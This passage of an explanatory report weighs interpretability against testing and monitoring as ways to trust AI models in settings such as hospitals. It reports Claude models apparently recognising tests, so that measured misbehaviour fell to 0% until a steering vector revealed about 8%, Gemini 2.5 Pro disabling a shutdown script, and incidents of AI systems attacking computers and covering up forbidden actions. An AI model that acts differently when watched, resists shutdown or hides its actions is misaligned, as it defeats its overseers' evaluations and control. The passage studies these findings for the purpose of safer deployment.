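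The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions but tended to become less systematic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Such a trend can result partly from how error-incoherence is calculated. In the example above, it equals the share of correct runs, so a model that improved from 70% to 90% on that question would have a higher error-incoherence while making a third as many errors. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different version of the formula, based on the probabilities of the answers, but report similar results with three versions.

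The inconsistent part of the error is fairly easy to reduce. When the team averaged several o4-mini answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. In the example, averaging ten answers would lower the error from 0.30 to about 0.11, made up of 0.09 from bias and 0.021 from variance. Since the model is right in 70% of runs, a majority vote of 11 runs would be right about 92% of the time, but if it instead chose the same wrong answer in 70% of runs, the vote would be wrong equally often.

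Agents often can't use this remedy, because they can't undo an action such as deleting a file and then take a vote. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments don't settle this. The tasks had clear right answers, and the team warns that systematic error could come to dominate as a model improves if developers train it toward the wrong goal. The commercial models tested are also several generations old.

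The study also does not show that any error is irreducible, because it sets the irreducible-error term of the standard formula to zero. It does show why many individual errors are hard to predict from the prompt, since the same prompt leads to success in one run and failure in another. These errors may still have an explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, each run used different worked examples in the prompt as well as different random numbers, so some of the "inconsistent" errors may have been consistent responses to particular examples. Where only the random numbers differed, an engineer who had recorded them could usually repeat the failed run and look for the token at which it went wrong.

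### Rules that no person can grasp

Even if a short enough rule exists and a computer finds it, people might not be able to understand it. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who applies AI to physics, expects computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes his view from an excerpt of a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science", because physics aims to understand everything from first principles. But he also thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable parts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a similar worry that the terabytes of weights in AI models may not compress into anything a person could understand.

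In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), including Been Kim of Google DeepMind, tested whether human players could learn chess concepts from AlphaZero. This program learned chess without human games and plays far better than any person. The team looked for directions in its activations that corresponded to a plan, meaning a sequence of moves with a purpose. They kept a direction only if another AI system that lacked the corresponding concept could learn it and use it to solve a task, and if the concept contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

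The team then turned the concepts into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a piece with a rook on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose. Their comments suggested that they understood at least some of its plans.

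The experiment shows that human experts can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge that was new to them. It can't show how much of that knowledge they could learn, because the team had selected concepts that another learner could pick up. With only four players, it's also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice. Newsroom America adds that it was hard to judge how complete the grandmasters' understanding was, and that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A physicist who could find the right answer but not explain the method to colleagues would probably not be satisfied.

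Learning to play like AlphaZero is also different from knowing when it will lose. Schut and colleagues cite evidence that deliberately altered inputs can mislead it, and the grandmasters' puzzles were about its good moves. People may be able to forecast its bad moves using a rule they don't understand. A program could apply a rule with a million conditions to every new position. A hospital could use a similar program to predict when a medical model will be wrong, and check the program's warnings against the errors the model went on to make. The doctors would then know which answers to question, but they could not tell a patient why the model had been wrong.

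## Choosing between understanding a system and managing its failures

A hospital that must decide this year whether to use a model can't wait for researchers to settle how much of its behavior can be explained. It can use only models that people can read, or accept one that nobody understands if it does well in trials. It can also rely on research into the model's broad patterns instead of its parts, or require only as much understanding as a particular job needs. Some failures will remain under any of these policies, so the hospital also needs to know how well it can limit them.

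### Using only models that people can read

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network made the best predictions, with an AUC-ROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum that people can read. But another model, which consisted of written rules, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective. Following the rule and sending such patients home would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their risk.

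The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and the researchers could have corrected it for asthma. They still decided against using it on patients, because it might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody would think to look for. Caruana and colleagues later showed that a readable model need not give up so much accuracy. Theirs had the form

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + ...

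with some further terms for pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at each term separately. If the asthma term is −0.7 (an invented value), asthma multiplies the odds of death by exp(−0.7), or about one half, and a doctor who knows better can set the term to zero. The model was about as accurate as methods that people can't read.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation attached to a black box must sometimes disagree with it, since an explanation that always agreed would be a readable model that could replace the black box. If the explanation is correct in 90% of cases, one person in ten gets a false reason, and nobody knows which one. Rudin's examples of readable models include a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within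 two years. The list uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offenses, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program US courts use, which draws on more than 130 factors.

Rudin told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that her view goes back to work on New York's power grid. The data included barely readable repair tickets and cable records from the 1880s. A black-box model suggested repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was wrong with both the models and the data. After their corrections, the simple models became more accurate than the black boxes.

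Rudin also has a mathematical reason to expect simple models to do well. When luck plays a large part in an outcome, many different models fit the data about equally well. Statisticians call these models a Rashomon set, and a large set often contains a simple model. Suppose nobody can predict loan defaults with more than 70% accuracy. A test on 2,000 borrowers has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so it would hardly distinguish a complex model that reaches 70% from a simple one that reaches 69%.

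This argument is strongest for noisy outcomes and data in tables. The results on wide tables, where standard statistical methods kept working and Claude did not, support it. The argument is much weaker for translating a letter or repairing a program, where the input largely determines which outputs are right and a more complex model can do far better. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in AI Frontiers, made this point about pictures in 2018, arguing that if simple rules could recognize a pedestrian, programmers would have written them long ago. No readable model does what large language models do, so a hospital that insists on readable models has to give up those uses.

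A hospital could compromise by using a language model to turn doctors' notes into a table and a readable model to make the prediction from that table. The language model would still make mistakes, but a nurse could check each entry against the notes. Reading a model helps only people who know enough to spot its errors. The doctors recognized the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew how hospitals treat asthma.

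### Relying on trials

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without agreement on how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful evidence that something works matters more than an explanation.

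Medicine also has cases in which a treatment based on a partly correct explanation harmed patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a controlled trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

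A trial has to test the model in the way people will use it. The asthma rule would have passed a test on old patient records, because asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. Only a trial in which the model's predictions affected treatment could have revealed the danger. London accepts this kind of limit and would restrict such systems to tasks for which they have been shown to work.

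Afroogh and colleagues make a similar proposal for AI in general. They distinguish trust, which is a psychological state, from reliance, which needs only consistent performance and outputs that experts can check. They also cite Hoffman, who reviewed 34 explanation systems and found that most gave shallow explanations. If the available explanations are poor, a buyer loses little by doing without them.

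The comparison with medicine is less reassuring for a commercial language model. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule every year, but a company may replace its model within months, and users keep finding new things to ask it. A drug trial also usually covers one condition, whereas nobody has run a trial of a chatbot on everything people use it for.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worries about what happens as such systems accumulate. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he calls the practice of taking answers now and leaving explanations for later "intellectual debt". One unexplained drug may be worth using. But if nobody knows how 20 drugs work, only tests can show how they interact, and they form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. The same is true of 20 AI systems that use each other's outputs.

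Zittrain gives an example from Amazon, where a biologist found a used book about flies on sale for more than a million dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 1.2706 times the first. Each round of changes multiplied both prices by about 1.27, until one copy cost more than $23 million. Anyone could have understood either rule easily, but nobody had examined the two together, so reading every model before use would not have been enough to prevent the problem. It would have made the problem much easier to work out, though, because multiplying the two factors shows that the prices must rise.

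### Studying the system at a higher level

In their AI Frontiers article, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that people can understand AI models, but not by starting from neurons and circuits. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Someone who has just parked often can't say why they chose that space over the next one, because too many small influences played a part. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the outputs of large neural networks to be hard to explain for the same reason. Even if researchers found a short description of a network, it would cover typical cases and lose the exceptions, where many failures happen.

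Critics of interpretability research also point to its past results. A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried another dataset and found that it responded to quite different sentences. In Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Models also often keep their overall behavior when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that single parts reveal little. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from such research "roughly nonexistent".

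They prefer representation engineering, which involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with a trait such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives.

Interpretability researchers accept part of this criticism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that they were disappointed by progress toward reverse-engineering whole networks, but they credit the field with discovering, for example, that models plan ahead without writing the plan down and have features for people they have learned about. Cammarata is much more optimistic, writing that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. AI agents can run the experiments in large numbers,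 which answers the complaint about months of work on one task. But a clear label for every neuron would not be a short description of the network.

The point about exceptions is the best of these arguments, but it also counts against the higher-level approach. A single pattern for honesty is also a short description and can miss unusual cases. The comparison with the weather has a similar weakness. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have well-tested equations for pressure, temperature and wind. Nobody has found equations like these for language models, so a hospital that chose this policy might make its model more honest on average without knowing when it would still be dishonest.

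### Understanding as much as the job needs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. Nanda and colleagues now start from a practical problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. They give several reasons. Models are now capable enough to show the behavior that safety researchers worry about, so there is more to study. Existing methods struggle with long chains of thought and with agents that take many actions. Sparse autoencoders still have large errors that show no sign of disappearing, and backup components make ablation results hard to interpret. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years.

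Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against its developers' intentions, and the rate unexpectedly came out at 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a steering vector:

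v = activations on a prompt that suggests a test − activations on one that doesn't

new activations = old activations − c × v

Here c sets the strength of the correction. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers had a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than a vector from one pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues warn that it's hard to rule out a side effect of the intervention as the cause of such a result. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would be a useful control.

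Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority over everything else, the model always complied, as this explanation predicted.

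Other researchers think this policy gives up too much. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum objected that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that research with a ten-year horizon will miss discoveries of that kind. Nanda and colleagues had already written in the post that such an objection might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they expected too many to be doing so already. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when researchers judge interpretability by the same scores as simpler methods, only work that raises the scores survives, whether or not it improves understanding.

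Anthropic has moved in the same direction for somewhat different reasons. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team continues some basic research. Lindsey emphasizes a growing need for such work rather than the disappointing progress that DeepMind's team emphasized. He worries that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, and he cites incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which details of the situation led it to act.

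Anthropic had already used partial understanding in this way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewarded descriptions only for being good enough to rebuild the activations, not for being faithful, so the researchers confirmed the findings with other methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words.

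Neither laboratory now offers buyers the prospect of a complete explanation. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, says the most ambitious version of the field that Nanda once hoped for is "probably dead". A hospital that waits for a complete explanation could wait indefinitely, but it can expect answers to narrower questions if it knows which ones to ask.

### What a clean test record proves

Whatever a hospital understands about its model, it will also want to test it. Suppose it runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

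(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The 30,000 tests in the last row would take 2,500 hours if a doctor needed five minutes to judge each answer. The tests also have to be independent. If a team produces 1,000 tests by rewording 100 cases ten times each, and the model treats all ten versions of a case alike, the team has effectively run 100 tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.3%.

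The tests must resemble the cases the model will meet in use, too. Suppose that a share s of next year's patients are of a kind missing from the tests. The tests give no information about them, so in the worst case the model fails on all of them:

upper limit = (1 − s) × 3 / n + s

With 1,000 tests without a failure and s at 1%, the limit rises from 0.3% to 1.3%. A million more tests of the old kind would lower it only to 1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the change in the inputs was whether the model was being tested. Someone who had run 1,000 of Anthropic's original tests without a failure would have calculated a limit of 0.3%, but the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases once the steering vector made it less aware of being tested.

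Knowing the mechanism could help with this part. If researchers know the steps behind the model's correct answers and find the same steps on the new patients, the hospital has some reason to extend its old results to them. When the currency format changed in the questions about prices, checking the steps still predicted errors fairly well, while the probe became almost useless. An explanation can also suggest new cases to test, as the account of line breaking suggested "@@". But nobody knows the steps behind a typical medical answer, so for now the hospital has to collect new cases and test the model on them.

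### Several checks with the same blind spot

A hospital can also run several checks on each answer before anyone acts on it. If each of three checks misses 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, then all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of errors, which is ten out of every 10,000.

The misses are unlikely to be independent, since some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose that 5% of errors fool all three checks, and each check misses 5.3% of the others independently. Each check still misses 10% of errors overall, so a separate test of each would show nothing unusual. Together, however, they miss

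0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%

which lets about 500 of the 10,000 errors through. Even if only 1% of errors fool all the checks, about 107 get through, more than ten times the figure for independent misses. Three copies of the same language model will share many blind spots, and so may models from different companies that learned from much the same text.

To measure the combined rate, the hospital would have to plant known errors that resemble real ones and count how many pass all three checks. The limit of 3/n applies here as well, so it would take 3,000 planted errors, all of them caught, to support a figure of 0.1%. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check independently flags 5% of correct answers, the three together flag 14% of them.

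A change in the inputs can make checks fail together. If a laboratory starts to report a blood test in different units, the model and two other models that check its answer may all misread the result in the same way. A check on the activations might fail for different reasons from a check on the text, and the DeepMind team lists such separate evidence as a strength of interpretability. But the web agent's probe failed when the format of a list changed, so the hospital would have to test the checks together rather than assume that they miss errors independently.

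### Passing doubtful cases to a person

The theorems on unavoidable errors leave room for a model that declines to answer, and a hospital can choose how often it should. Suppose that a doctor's review of a case costs r and a wrong answer costs c. Using an answer that has a probability p of being right costs (1 − p) × c on average. The hospital should use the model's answer if this is less than r, which means

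p > 1 − r / c

If a doctor's review costs €20 and an error costs €100, a review is worth paying for when the system's probability of being correct is below 80%. If doctors get 5% of the reviewed cases wrong, their errors add an average of €5 to the cost of each review, and the threshold falls to 75%.

The 1,000 invented answers that illustrated calibration also show the cost of abstention. The model gave 500 of them with an average confidence of 90%. If the hospital uses only those, doctors have to review the other 500, including 240 that the model got right. The model is wrong on 20% of the answers the hospital uses, compared with 36% of all 1,000. But because the model is overconfident, errors cost an average of 0.2 × €100 = €20 per answer used. The hospital therefore saves nothing compared with having a doctor who makes no mistakes review those answers too.

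If a new group of patients then lowers the accuracy of these answers to 60%, as in the earlier example, errors cost an average of €40 per answer. The hospital can catch this by having doctors also review a random sample of the confident answers. With 50 reviews a week, it would expect about 20 errors instead of the usual 10, a large enough difference to notice within a week or two.

If researchers have identified the model's internal steps, a check on those steps could also trigger a review when confidence stays high.

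### Which policy suits which use

The amount of evidence a user needs depends on how much damage an error can do. A few hundred tests are enough for a system that suggests film titles. But if each use of a system is worth €10 and each failure costs €1 million, using it pays off only if it fails less than once in 100,000 uses. Showing this by testing alone takes 300,000 tests without a failure. A developer who can't run that many tests has to reduce the damage a failure does, for example by making an agent's actions reversible, or find another kind of evidence.

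Understanding how a model works matters least when someone can easily check each output. If a theorem is stated correctly, a proof that passes a computer's proof checker is correct however the model found it. Good tests give a company nearly the same assurance about programs that a model writes. But a hospital can't check a prediction that a patient will recover safely at home until it is too late to change the decision, so it needs a reason to trust the prediction beforehand. If the prediction comes from a table of measurements, an interpretable model is the obvious first choice, and the hospital should use a black box only if it has done better in a trial.

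The third consideration is how much the inputs may change. A camera that inspects one product under fixed lighting will capture roughly the same images next year as it does now, so its test record remains informative. Users of a public chatbot invent new requests every day, some of them intended to make it fail. The more the inputs can change, the less informative a test record is, and the more useful even partial knowledge of how the model works becomes.

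Finally, an organization may have to explain a decision to the person it affects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision significantly affects a person, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems are listed in Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most medical devices come under other parts of the Act, but Annex III includes systems for emergency triage.

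It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general starting date. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of the rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter will apply to Annex III systems only from December 2, 2027. Article 86, which contains the right, is in the ninth chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, the right has existed since August. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk systems and owes no such explanations.

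An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people a right to information about the logic of fully automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be. This is a contrastive explanation, which a bank can produce for any model by changing the applicant's data and running the model again, without knowing how the network works. An applicant who suspects that the model treats a whole group of people unfairly would need more, such as a readable model whose rule they could check.
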